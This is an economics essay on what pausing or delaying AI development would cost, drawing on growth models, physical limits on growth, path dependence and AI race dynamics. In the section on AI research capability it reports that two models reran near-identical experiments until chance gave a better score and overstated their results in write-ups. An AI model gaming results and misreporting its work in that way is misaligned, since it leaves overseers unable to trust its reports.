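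But a share cannot rise forever, and much of past growth came from such temporary increases. For Our Posterity also cites an estimate that these increases account for 1.7 percentage points of the 2 percent annual growth in the United States since the 1950s. Jones doubts that better education could replace a growing population indefinitely. If each generation spends about 16 years in school, each will be highly skilled, but no more so than the one before.

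AI is a stronger reason to doubt that a temporary delay would become permanent. Jones's limit exists only because research effort shrinks towards zero, so any effort that doesn't shrink with the population removes it. If AI systems permanently did a tenth as much research as people do today and never improved, knowledge would reach 1.6 times its present level in about 200 years. Human researchers alone would never reach that level. A ten-year halt to both human and AI research would delay reaching it by about 50 years.

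AI systems already do some research, and they would continue to during any pause that left existing models in use. Jones lists AI among the reasons his model could fail to predict the future. The main uncertainty is whether a much smaller population could keep the chip factories and power stations running, since they too have large fixed costs.

The Empty Planet also may not be a disaster. Kortum (2022), in comments also titled *The End of Economic Growth?*, imagined the last million people on Earth and was not sure he cared if they were only 2.7 times richer than people today. This reply is reasonable if stagnation means losing only some extra income, but weaker if it also prevents a transition that would have made people many times richer.

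### Other ways to get stuck

A delayed economy could also get stuck in slow growth without any fall in population. In Suzusho's model (*AI Investment and Economic Growth*, 2026), AI raises a company's productivity only if the company invests more than a minimum amount. Workers learn the skills to use AI only if they expect companies to invest, and companies invest only if workers have those skills. The same economy can therefore settle into either fast or slow growth, depending on what people expect. A pause that convinced workers and companies that AI was not coming back could push it into slow growth. But expectations can change much faster than population, and Suzusho recommends that governments lower the cost of adopting AI and support training.

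A falling population is more dangerous if AI development is halted with no end date. Suppose governments banned further AI development until someone proved it safe, and also stopped researchers from using existing models. Growth would then depend on human researchers alone, and if their numbers fell, knowledge would approach Jones's limit. If governments lifted the ban only generations later, the world might by then have too few researchers and too small an economy to build advanced AI.

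## What if growth feeds on itself until it reaches a ceiling?

The number of human researchers may shrink with the population, but AI systems that do research could add to their own numbers. Better AI would then mean more research effort, which would produce better AI. A one-year pause would delay both that year's discoveries and the AI researchers that would have made the next ones. If the feedback is strong enough, the percentage gap between an economy with the pause and one without it would widen every year until something stops the growth.

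### When feedback makes growth accelerate

In the idea production function, new knowledge per year is proportional to research effort raised to the power λ times existing knowledge, A, raised to the power φ. If research effort rises in proportion to A^*m*, new knowledge per year is proportional to A^(φ + λ*m*). Knowledge then grows at a constant percentage rate if this exponent is 1, while an exponent above 1 makes the growth rate rise as knowledge accumulates, which is hyperbolic growth.

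Feedback alone is common. For example, better computer chips run better tools for designing chips, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore looks for a stricter condition, in which AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress even if the supply of human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stops growing.

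Effort can rise with knowledge in two ways. One runs through software: if a discovery lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, *m* is 1. The other runs through output, since a richer economy can build more machines and put them to work on research. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in a chapter on AI and growth, give a condition for this second route. When machines do all the research, growth explodes if

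1/(1−α) × λ/(1−φ) > 1

Here α is the percentage by which output rises when the economy has 1 percent more machines. The first factor is the percentage that a 1 percent gain in knowledge eventually adds to output, and so to the number of machines. The second is the percentage that a 1 percent gain in research effort eventually adds to knowledge. Their product is the further percentage gain in knowledge that an initial 1 percent gain eventually produces. If it is greater than 1, growth speeds up.

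Davidson's condition for AI software has the same form without the first factor, because better software adds researchers directly. The table applies both conditions to the figures from Bloom and colleagues, with λ set to 1.

| What AI automates | Value of λ/(1−φ) | Return from one trip round the loop | Does growth accelerate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research, but production still needs people (α = 1/3) | 0.32, as in the whole US economy | 0.48 | No |
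| All research and nearly all production (α = 0.95) | 0.32 | 6.4 | Yes |
| Software research, if it is like research in general | 0.32 | 0.32 | No |
| Software research, if it is like chip research | 5 | 5 | Yes |

With returns of 0.32, automated research leads to an explosion only once α passes 0.68, about twice its present value. Trammell and Korinek (2023) reach a compatible conclusion in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of many models that the *Annual Review of Economics* published in 2026. They find that automating research would speed up the transformation but might not cause it alone, whereas automating production would raise growth dramatically in nearly all the models.

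Aghion and colleagues' simplest case is an economy in which machines can do everything people do, including building more machines. Output then grows exponentially even if the machines never improve. If each machine also becomes able to build more machines per year, growth accelerates. For example, the number of machines might double in the first year and triple in the second. This acceleration is milder than hyperbolic growth because output stays finite at every date, so Aghion and colleagues distinguish the two.

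Growth can still be very fast when production depends on a scarce resource. Trammell and Korinek add land to their model and assume it receives 5 percent of income. If technology improves at a constant rate, growth stops accelerating and settles at 20 times that rate, compared with 1.5 times when production needs people. Technology that improves by 1 percent a year would therefore support growth of 20 percent a year.

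Tasks that AI cannot do are a more serious obstacle. If research needs some human work that nothing else can replace, that work eventually limits how fast research advances, and more automation gives only a temporary boost. Research on AI also needs computing power for experiments and data for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* allows that higher output may pay for more of both, which could loosen these limits, though much more slowly than software improves.

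### How much research AI can do unaided

AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, now finish much of the routine research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

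If agents did 46 percent of all research work instantly, and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go 1.85 times as fast. At 23 percent, it would go 1.3 times as fast. These speeds are upper limits, since people still have to hand over the tasks and check the results. Automating a fixed share of the work speeds up research only once. For growth to keep accelerating, the automated share has to keep rising, or the remaining human work has to become unnecessary.

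METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small pilot, found that a newer model helped people more. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model further. Some worked with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and others with its newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. The feedback needs gains like this from one model to the next, but this one comes from a single well-defined task on which progress was easy to measure.

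AI did much worse when it had to choose its own direction. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics chip time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after a correction for how much its method slowed training, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both overstated their results in their write-ups.

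Newer models that probably remembered the published method still did not fully match it, so coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty. One method is a narrow basis for judging all AI research, and Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast". But people still do some of the work that limits the speed of AI research, and nobody has shown that the existing feedback is strong enough to sustain itself.

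### A pause on a hyperbolic path

Suppose the feedback does become strong enough, and output's yearly increase is proportional to output squared. Let output be 1 now and growth be 3 percent a year. The growth rate is then always 3 percent times output, so when output has doubled, the economy grows at 6 percent. Output in year *t* is

1 / (1 − 0.03*t*)

The first doubling takes 16.7 years, the second 8.3 and the third 4.2. Each takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into 33.3 years. In general, a path with exponent *p* and present growth rate *g* becomes infinite after 1/((*p* − 1)*g*) years. At the same growth rate, this takes 67 years for an exponent of 1.5 and 333 years for an exponent of 1.1, so a path with a combined exponent only slightly above 1 would look almost like steady growth for a very long time.

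Output in a real economy cannot become infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes two limits on growth. The time each generation of AI takes to build the next cannot fall to zero, because the fastest feedback loops improve only a small part of what makes AI better at research. The growth rate would therefore stop rising at some very high value. Later, technology would reach its maximum level. For simplicity, suppose growth stays hyperbolic until output reaches a ceiling of 100 times its present level. Output reaches that ceiling in year 33.

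Now suppose everything stands still for one year at the start and then follows the same path.

| Year | Output without a pause | Output after a one-year pause | Output gap | Total loss so far, in years of present output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.43 | 1.37 | 4% | 0.4 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 7% | 1.4 |
| 30 | 10 | 7.7 | 23% | 7.7 |
| 33 | 100 | 25 | 75% | 45 |
| 34 and later | 100 | 100 | none | 99 |

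The paused economy reaches each level of output one year late. The percentage gap widens because the growth rate rises, and an economy that is about to quadruple in a year is three quarters smaller if it is a year late. The gap disappears in year 34 and never returns, even though the percentages up to year 33 make the damage from the pause look severe and worsening.

More than half of the total loss occurs in the last year before the delayed economy reaches the ceiling, and only about 8 percent occurs in the first 30 years. Someone tracking output during and after the pause would therefore learn almost nothing about the size of the loss until shortly before then.

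A ceiling closes the gap that a delay opens. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença 2026) models poorer countries that adopt AI ten years after the richest ones, and its model has no ceiling. AI gradually adds 16 percentage points to growth, and the percentage gap between the paths with and without the delay widens for 25 years. After that, both paths grow equally fast. Income on the late path stays at about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay, because the model "contains no force that closes" the gap. If ordinary growth is 2.5 percent a year, as the paper assumes for these countries, the late path ends up 8.6 years behind and would reach any ceiling that much later.

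### Why the shape of the path does not matter

The loss of 99 years of present output in the example does not depend on hyperbolic growth. It follows from the time shift alone.

On the undelayed path, output (or welfare) at time *t* is *u*(*t*), which starts at *u*₀, eventually reaches a ceiling *C*, and stays there. A pure time shift of length Δ keeps the delayed path at *u*₀ until time Δ, after which it equals *u*(*t* − Δ). We can compare the two paths' totals up to some late date *T*.

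1. The undelayed total is the area under *u* from 0 to *T*.
2. The delayed total is Δ × *u*₀, for the time spent waiting, plus the area under *u* from 0 to *T* − Δ, because the delayed economy gets that far along the old path by date *T*.
3. Subtracting cancels the whole area from 0 to *T* − Δ. What remains is the area under *u* from *T* − Δ to *T*, minus Δ × *u*₀.
4. If *T* is late enough, *u* equals *C* for all of that last stretch, so its area is Δ × *C*.

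The loss is therefore Δ × (*C* − *u*₀). The growth between the start and the ceiling cancels out because the delayed economy goes through the same growth later. In the example, Δ is one year, *C* is 100 and *u*₀ is 1, so the loss is 99. This is Ord's rule for a delay, with the ceiling as the final level.

This result lets us calculate the total cost of a delay without predicting how sudden the transition will be, but that cost depends almost entirely on the ceiling. If the ceiling were 1,000 times present output, the same one-year pause would cost 999 years of present output, although the first 33 years would look exactly the same. It therefore matters a great deal whether physical limits allow such a ceiling and whether people who are already rich would gain much from reaching it.

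A ten-year pause would lose the equivalent of 990 years of output at today's level. That is about 14 percent of what the economy would produce in the first century without the pause, and about 0.001 percent of what it would produce in the first million years.

### What discounting changes

With a discount rate, the shape of the path matters again, because reaching the ceiling soon is worth more than reaching it late. Let *W* be the discounted value of the undelayed path. The delayed path has the same value reduced by the factor e^(−ρΔ), plus the discounted value of waiting at *u*₀, which is (1 − e^(−ρΔ)) × *u*₀/ρ. Subtracting both from *W* gives

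loss = (1 − e^(−ρΔ)) × (*W* − *u*₀/ρ)

The term *u*₀/ρ is the value of staying at the present level forever, so the second bracket is the value of the whole transition. A delay loses a fixed fraction of that value. At a discount rate of 2 percent, the fraction is 2 percent for a one-year delay, 5.8 percent for three years and 18 percent for ten. As ρ approaches zero, the loss approaches Δ × (*C* − *u*₀).

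The next table gives the loss from delaying each of four growth paths by one year without otherwise changing it. All four start at present output and rise to the same ceiling. The loss is in years of present output, counted as if output were welfare.

| Path to 100 times present output | Years to the ceiling | No discounting | ρ = 1% | ρ = 2% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, starting at 3% growth | 33 | 99 | 72 | 52 | 20 |
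| Hyperbolic until growth reaches 30%, then steady | 38 | 99 | 70 | 50 | 18 |
| Steady growth of 10% | 46 | 99 | 69 | 48 | 18 |
| Steady growth of 3% | 154 | 99 | 31 | 11 | 1.4 |

A delay costs nearly the same on each of the first three paths, even though some are much more sudden than others, because all three reach the ceiling within about half a century. The speed limit that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* predicts makes little difference either. A delay costs the economy with 3 percent growth less. That economy loses the same 99 years of output in total, but mostly in the 22nd century, and a positive discount rate makes output that far in the future almost worthless today.

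People who expect fast AI-driven growth should therefore expect a larger loss from delay than people who expect slow growth, even if they agree on the ceiling. At a discount rate of 2 percent, the loss is nearly five times as large.

### Which stocks stand still?

A pure time shift requires that nothing relevant changes during the pause. Knowledge, machines, skills and computing power would all have to be the same at the end as at the beginning, and no proposed slowdown would hold them all fixed.

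AI capability comes closest to standing still if companies stop training new models. Even then, the feedback stops only partly. Existing models would stay in use, but there would be no better models to increase the research effort again.

Other growth also continues during a delay. Suppose that 2 points of today's 3 percent growth would continue during a one-year pause. Output would be 2 percent higher when the pause ended, a level the economy would have reached in eight months without it. The economy would therefore reach the ceiling only four months late, and the total loss would fall from 99 years of present output to 34.

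Continued growth of 2 percent a year during the pause offsets much less of the loss if the pause comes later. By year 30, the economy in the example would otherwise be growing at 30 percent a year.

| One-year pause starting in | What continues during the pause | Delay in reaching the ceiling | Total loss, in years of present output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | Nothing | 12 months | 99 |
| Year 0 | Growth of 2% a year | 4 months | 34 |
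| Year 30 | Nothing | 12 months | 90 |
| Year 30 | Growth of 2% a year | 11 months | 84 |

An early pause loses less output than a late one, mainly because AI accounts for only a small part of growth at that point. A late pause would delay almost the whole path of output by the length of the pause. It would also be far more noticeable, leaving output a year later over a quarter below its expected level, compared with about 1 percent for an early pause. People who want to slow AI for safety therefore have a reason to prefer an early pause, if it would reduce the danger as much as a late one. It might not, if Amodei is right that earlier models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour.

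A growing stock of chips would make the delay in reaching the ceiling shorter than the pause, and a loss of researchers or machines would make it longer.

Companies automate a task when a machine does it more cheaply than a person, so both falling machine costs and rising wages bring automation closer. Suppose machine costs halve every three years, as in one of Latham-Proença's calculations, and wages rise by 2 percent a year. If machines stopped improving for a year, automation would be delayed by about 11 months rather than a full year, because wages would keep rising.

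Trammell and Korinek argue that if machines that can do all work can be built at some cost, rising wages will eventually make them profitable, even if the machines never improve. They conclude that rapid growth "will likely prevail at some point", whether or not it is close now. On this view, even a long halt in AI development would only postpone rapid growth, provided wages kept rising. A falling population could stop wages from rising in the long run, because they depend on knowledge continuing to grow.

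## Do physical limits make delay cheaper or dearer?

If a delayed economy eventually reaches the same ceiling on output as an early one, it loses only what it missed on the way there. Physics sets some ceiling, because an economy needs energy and matter and can reach only a finite amount of each. But stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses the light, and distant galaxies are moving out of reach. A delayed economy could therefore have a lower ceiling than an early one.

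### How far growth can go

In *This Can't Go On*, the writer Holden Karnofsky calculates that if the world economy grew by 2 percent a year for another 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and people could not travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. An economy that doubled every year would reach the same limit within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month within about 20 years.

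Heat would become a problem on Earth much sooner, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. According to Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, if energy use keeps growing at about its usual rate, the Earth's surface will be hot enough to boil water in a little over 400 years, whatever the source of the energy.

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) estimated the power available to a civilisation that used all the sunlight reaching its planet, all the light from its star or all the light from its galaxy. Humanity controls about 12 trillion watts. The table shows how long it would take to reach each limit if energy use grew as fast as output.

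| Source of power | Multiple of present use | At 2% growth | At 10% growth | At 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 17,000 | 490 years | 97 years | 32 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 33 trillion | 1,560 years | 310 years | 104 years |
| All the stars in the Milky Way | 3 × 10^24 | 2,820 years | 565 years | 188 years |

The dates in the last row are impossible, since light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. But at growth rates of 10 to 30 percent, the economy would reach the first limit in three decades to a century. People who expect explosive growth from AI therefore have the most reason to think that a gap caused by delay would close fairly soon.

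Output need not grow in step with energy or materials, however. *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* responds to readers who told Karnofsky that people could keep improving the quality of life without using more resources. In his original post, he accepted that people might one day run several of today's economies on each atom, but thought this would require far greater changes in human life than any so far. Better use of resources would raise the limit on output and postpone the date when growth stops. To remove the limit altogether, people would have to keep doubling the value they get from each atom every 35 years, forever.

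### What a limit does to the loss

With no limit on growth, a delay reduces output in every later year by the same percentage. If output grew by 2 percent a year for as long as humanity lasted, pausing everything for one year would remove about 2 percent of all future output, however long the future was. Ord likewise argues that, on an exponential path, moving progress forward makes every later moment better by the same proportion, but he doubts that value could grow exponentially over very long periods.

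With a fixed ceiling, a pure time shift of one year loses a year at the ceiling minus a year at today's level. If humanity spent a million years near the ceiling, that loss would be about one millionth of the total, or 0.0001 percent instead of 2 percent. In this sense, physical limits make the loss from delay far smaller.

The speed of light slows growth but does not stop it at a fixed level. A civilisation spreading in all directions at a steady speed would occupy a volume that grew with the cube of time, and Ord suggests that value might follow the same path in the long run. After *t* years, a civilisation that set out one year late would be behind by a fraction of about 3/*t*, which is 0.3 percent after a thousand years and 0.0003 percent after a million. It would always be one year behind, and the absolute gap would keep growing, but that gap would become a negligible share of the total.

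Growth with the cube of time requires each new place to go on producing value, as a star does by shining. If each place instead held a fixed stock of materials that people could use only once, the yearly gain would depend on the number of places reached that year, and so would grow with the square of time. The late civilisation would then be behind by about 2/*t*.

### Starlight that nobody uses

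The argument that delay wastes resources comes mainly from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He observed that stars are already shining on empty space, and that an advanced civilisation could have used their energy to support people with lives worth living. Each year of delay in settling other star systems therefore means fewer such lives, and he tried to estimate the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own.

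In "Astronomical Waste", Nick Bostrom started with the roughly 10^13 stars in the Virgo Supercluster. If each star powered a computer that performed 10^42 operations a second, and simulating a human mind took about 10^17 operations a second, the supercluster could support about 10^38 minds at a time. If each mind lived for a century, every century of delay would lose about 10^38 potential lives, or about 10^29 a second.

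His more cautious estimate includes only biological humans. If each star could support 10 billion of them, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people, and each second of delay would lose over ten trillion potential lives, more than a thousand times the world's present population.

These numbers matter most to people who think that creating more happy lives is good in itself. Someone who cares only about people who already exist, or will exist anyway, can accept Bostrom's arithmetic and still think that an empty supercluster is no loss. The calculation also assumes that nobody else would use the stars. Bostrom notes that the larger the region, the less sure we can be that no other civilisation would have settled parts of it first.

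The loss would also be smaller if people were not going to use the energy immediately. Ord mentions a suggestion that a civilisation might do best to gather resources early and use them much later, when it could get more out of the same energy. The loss from delay would then be mainly the energy that burned away or moved out of reach before people could secure it.

Bostrom thought safety mattered far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and any delay people could realistically cause would last for years or decades.

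### Galaxies moving out of reach

On the most widely accepted model of the universe, the expansion of space is speeding up, so light that leaves the Earth today can reach only galaxies that are now within about 16.5 billion light years. Ord calls this region the affectable universe and estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies.

The radius of the reachable universe is about 16.5 billion light years and shrinks by about one light year every year. Since volume depends on the cube of the radius, the yearly loss is about 3 parts in 16.5 billion, or roughly one part in five billion. That is about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second. At Bostrom's cautious figure of 10 billion people per star, three galaxies of 100 billion stars each could hold over 300 billion times the present population of the world.

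The proportional loss remains tiny for a very long time, as Ord's estimates show.

| Years of delay before setting out | Share of today's reachable galaxies still within reach |
|---|---|
| A million | 99.98% |
| Ten million | 99.8% |
| A hundred million | 98% |
| A billion | 80% |
| Ten billion | 20% |
| 150 billion | only the 55 galaxies of our own group |

The percentages are nearly the same for any spacecraft travelling at 2 to 100 percent of the speed of light. Speed matters much more than the starting date. A civilisation travelling at only a tenth of the speed of light would reach a thousandth as much matter as one travelling at close to light speed, whenever it left. Ord thinks a year's delay would be worthwhile if it raised the speed of spacecraft, or the quality of what people did on arrival, by even one part in five billion.

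Whether three galaxies or one part in five billion is the better measure of the loss depends on what the loss is compared with. Three galaxies are an enormous loss compared with anything people do for each other today. But a decision about how fast to develop AI may also affect how good the whole future is, or whether there is one, and those effects apply to all 20 billion galaxies. For that comparison, *The precipice* (Ord 2020) is right that "it is this relative reduction in our potential that matters".

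Suppose people eventually settled every galaxy within reach and stayed at that ceiling for *T* years. If they started one year later, they would lose one year at the ceiling. They would also lose some galaxies, which would lower the ceiling by one part in five billion for all *T* years. This second loss is larger only if *T* is more than five billion. If *T* were a trillion, it would equal 200 years at the ceiling, which is still only a five-billionth of the total.

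The delayed civilisation never makes up for the lost galaxies, so the loss is a true level effect of about 0.00000002 percent for each year of delay.

Ord warns that these limits, and so the loss, may not apply if the expansion of space does not keep accelerating, and he notes that some evidence casts doubt on the standard model. Discounting could also make the loss negligible. At a discount rate of 2 percent a year, welfare a thousand years from now counts for about one 500-millionth as much as welfare today, and people would need about 30 billion years to reach even half of the galaxies. Only someone who discounts future welfare very little or not at all has a reason to care about losing those galaxies.

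### How the path ends

In all these calculations, humanity reaches its ceiling and stays there until something ends its history. As Ord argues in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the loss from delay depends on whether that end comes on a fixed date or results from progress itself.

In a simple example, history lasts six years, and the quality of life is 1 in the first year, then 2, 4, 8, 10 and 10. If the history went on, quality would stay at 10. The table shows what happens if all progress comes one year earlier or one year later.

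| Change | Quality in each year, if the end date is fixed | Total | Quality in each year, if progress brings on the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 4, 8, 10, 10 | 35 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 10, 10 | 35 |
| One year's advance | 2, 4, 8, 10, 10, 10 | 44 | 2, 4, 8, 10, 10 | 34 |
| One year's delay | 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, 10 | 26 | 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, 10, 10 | 36 |

If the end date is fixed, speeding up progress by a year replaces a year at today's quality of 1 with a year at quality 10, a gain of 9, and a one-year delay loses the same amount. If progress itself brings on the end, speeding it up by a year makes both the good years and the end come a year sooner, so people lose a year at today's quality and get no more good years. A one-year delay then adds a year at today's quality without removing any good years.

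Ord's examples of fixed ends are the sun burning out, an asteroid impact and a supervolcano eruption. His examples of ends that progress might bring on include nuclear war, a slow decline through bureaucracy or decadence, and using up resources too early. He does not say which kind is more likely. The fossil record suggests that the risk of human extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 1,000 per century, so a fixed end is probably very far away. Humanity is likely to reach one only if it first survives the dangers it creates.

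Depending on the physical limit, delay can lose growth for good or only postpone it. Starlight is lost and distant galaxies move out of reach on a schedule that people cannot change, so a later start gets less of them. Mineral deposits and fuel shrink only when people use them. If humanity's history ended when such a stock ran out, a delay would push back the end and waste none of the stock.

If the chance of a fixed end is *p*, a year's delay in the example loses 9 with probability *p* and gains 1 otherwise, so it does harm on average if *p* is more than 10 percent. In general, delay is harmful on average if *p* exceeds present quality divided by final quality. With a ceiling 100 times the present level, any chance above 1 percent would be enough. A high ceiling therefore makes delay more harmful, even if humanity will probably bring about its own end. Ord regards this as a promising way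 to defend the value of progress, though he thinks its supporters still have to make the case.

The example assumes that progress does not change the chance of each kind of end, and that all kinds of progress move together. A pause in AI alone would delay some kinds of progress relative to others, and could affect the end date quite differently.

Discounting can make faster progress look worthwhile even when it hastens humanity's end, because the better years come sooner. Ord finds this defence troubling because it favours faster progress only because society gives less weight to the people who would lose the last year.

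### Replies and doubts

In a 2019 version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill expected growth, or at least the well-being it brings, to level off within a few thousand years. They thought reaching that level a year earlier would bring only a modest benefit if the population stays about the same size and people's capacity for well-being does not change.

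Settling the galaxy would change the answer. In their example, 10^17 people eventually live lives ten times as good as today's. One more year in that state would be worth over 100,000 times as much as the whole lives of everyone now alive. But they noted in a footnote that if progress also hastened humanity's end, advancing it by a year would only lose a year, a point Ord later developed.

*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, a blog post replying to Ord, argues that faster progress is probably still better. A civilisation that destroys itself ends early and has probably not spread far or governed itself well, so most of the value is likely to be in futures with a fixed end, where progress helps. The post concedes that this argument fails if self-inflicted ends are much more likely than fixed ones. For example, slowing down would be better if they were 15 times as likely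 and futures with a fixed end were only 10 times as valuable.

A one-year change affects only the first and last years, so comparing the total value of the two kinds of future is not quite the right test. When progress brings on the end, advancing progress by a year loses one year at today's quality, however long or rich that future would have been. The right comparison is between that year and a year at final quality, and it supports the writer's conclusion if the ceiling on quality is high. But the conclusion also depends on faster progress not making a self-inflicted end more likely, and the writer admits that haste tends to bring carelessness.

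Other critics doubt that any of these effects would last long enough to matter. Under what Greaves and MacAskill call the washing-out hypothesis, an action's effects may fade so quickly that the short-term ones outweigh the rest. The measurable benefits of a health programme, for example, probably disappear within a few decades or centuries, so it seems strange to expect a one-year delay to matter in a billion years.

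The effects of a delay in all progress fade less easily than those of a health programme. Technology in the year 3000 will depend on what people have invented by then, so a delayed civilisation will not catch up merely because time passes. But it could catch up if research effort grew. If effort grows steadily, the figures from Bloom and colleagues imply that a one-year halt in research would leave technology 16 days behind schedule after a century. A civilisation that set out for other galaxies 16 days late would lose about one part in 110 billion of what it could have reached. If research effort depended on AI that was itself a year late, the lag would not shrink in this way.

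The main loss from delay occurs even if the lag does not last for billions of years. Ord shows that a temporary advance is worth its length multiplied by the difference between the value of a year when the lead disappears and the value of a year now. By the same formula, a lag that disappears after two centuries loses almost as much value as a permanent one if growth has reached its ceiling by then. Growth could reach that ceiling within decades if AI makes it as explosive as some people expect. Only the lost galaxies, and the year that a delay might add or remove at the end of humanity's history, depend on the lag lasting much longer.

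## Would a delayed transition lead to the same future?

Treating the loss from a delay as a pure time shift assumes that the economy reaches the same ceiling, only later. A delay could also change the ceiling. Advanced AI might arrive three years late in a different country, by a different technical method or under different laws. If those differences lasted, the delayed future would differ in more than its timing.

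### History and expectations

An outcome is *path dependent* if it depends on the order of earlier events and not only on lasting conditions. A common cause is *increasing returns*, where an option becomes more attractive as more people choose it. Suppose AI developers can build models using approach X, which is easier for people to inspect, or approach Y, which is a little cheaper. Each works better when more developers use it, because they share tools and trained staff. If *s* is the share of developers using X, let the payoff be 1 + *s* for X and 1.2 + (1 − *s*) for Y. X then has the higher payoff when its share is above 60 percent, and Y does when it is below.

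Each year, a tenth of developers reconsider and take whichever approach pays more. If X starts with 65 percent, its share climbs towards 100 percent. Suppose X's developers accept a pause, Y's do not, and X loses three percentage points of its share for each year the pause lasts. After a one-year pause, X restarts at 62 percent, reaches 87 percent a decade later and keeps climbing towards 100 percent, so the delay has no lasting effect. After a two-year pause, it restarts at 59 percent, falls to 21 percent a decade later and eventually disappears.

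Expectations can override history. A developer in this example keeps a choice for ten years on average, so X's share over those years matters more than its share today. If X had 59 percent but everyone expected it to win and chose accordingly, its share would average nearly 80 percent over a developer's ten years, and choosing X would be worthwhile. As in Suzusho's model, a pause could therefore change the outcome just by changing what people expect.

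### What a few years could change

A delay might change which country leads. The AI Futures Project guesses that a follower six months behind would need a year to catch a leader that stopped. In Gan's model, this implies that the follower at first gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's ideas, though it has less to copy as it catches up. Nobody has measured that share. In the model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

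Gan also finds that some rules can make the leader safer but the world less safe. A monthly cap on risk, or a rule that companies use older models for research, slows the leader mostly near the end of development. If the follower keeps racing, it can catch up just when AI is most dangerous. Rules that reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety spread the delay more evenly.

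People disagree about how much it matters which country leads in AI. Anthropic, in a May 2026 paper on two scenarios for 2028, argued that democracies must lead because leading countries can shape the rules and norms that govern AI. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of stating such beliefs more confidently than the facts support. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that advocates of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate the winner's gains and neglect the alternatives.

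China may not be in an AI race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". It adds that widespread belief in this story might itself make China feel compelled to race.

Restrictions can also change how developers build AI. The United States began limiting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the limits over the next two years. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), Chinese developers turned to models that need less computing power and to chips that the rules still allowed. The controls may also have increased the value of models that people can download and adapt. A pause that limited chips might likewise favour software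 improvements, which Forethought worries could make AI's reasoning harder to follow.

### Why rivals keep racing

Whether a delay changes which company leads depends on how competitors respond. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in which companies differ in capability and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. A disaster would hurt all the companies equally, but each is still tempted to cut precautions to improve its chance of winning, which encourages its competitors to do the same.

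*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a company's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most cognitive work as well as people, while safety lowers the chance of catastrophe. If the same total resources are split among more companies, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

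When there are more than a critical number of companies, they race to AGI even though they expect reaching it to do them more harm than good. In a made-up example, three companies compete for a prize worth 10, and each would lose 100 in a catastrophe, even if it had dropped out of the race. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if all three race and 8 percent if one drops out. With all three racing, each expects to win about 3 and lose 10, for a total of −7. A company that drops out wins nothing and still expects to lose 8, so each company races, although all three would be better off if none did.

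Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI safer when there are fewer companies than the critical number and more dangerous when there are more. A company that can credibly commit to going slower should lead its competitors to slow down too (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). The paper also finds that a cautious public AI project could help in some circumstances. These results suggest that a pause could make the later race more dangerous if it gave lagging companies time to join the frontier. The chips that companies accumulated during the pause could make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how many competitors remained.

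*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced company gets ahead of that knowledge. Suppose both companies' profits would grow by 20 percent a year if they raced at top speed, and safety knowledge advances at half that speed. Slowing to match it would cut profit growth to 10 percent, so two equally advanced companies would benefit from slowing down only if racing carries an effective risk of disaster above 10 percent a year.

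Racing can persist above that point, because a company that stops alone does not make its rival safer. Racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either can be stable, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. Pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their newest models, since one could build a larger lead before its rival noticed. The companies in the model count only their own lost profits, and pacing would be easier to sustain if they also cared about harm to others.

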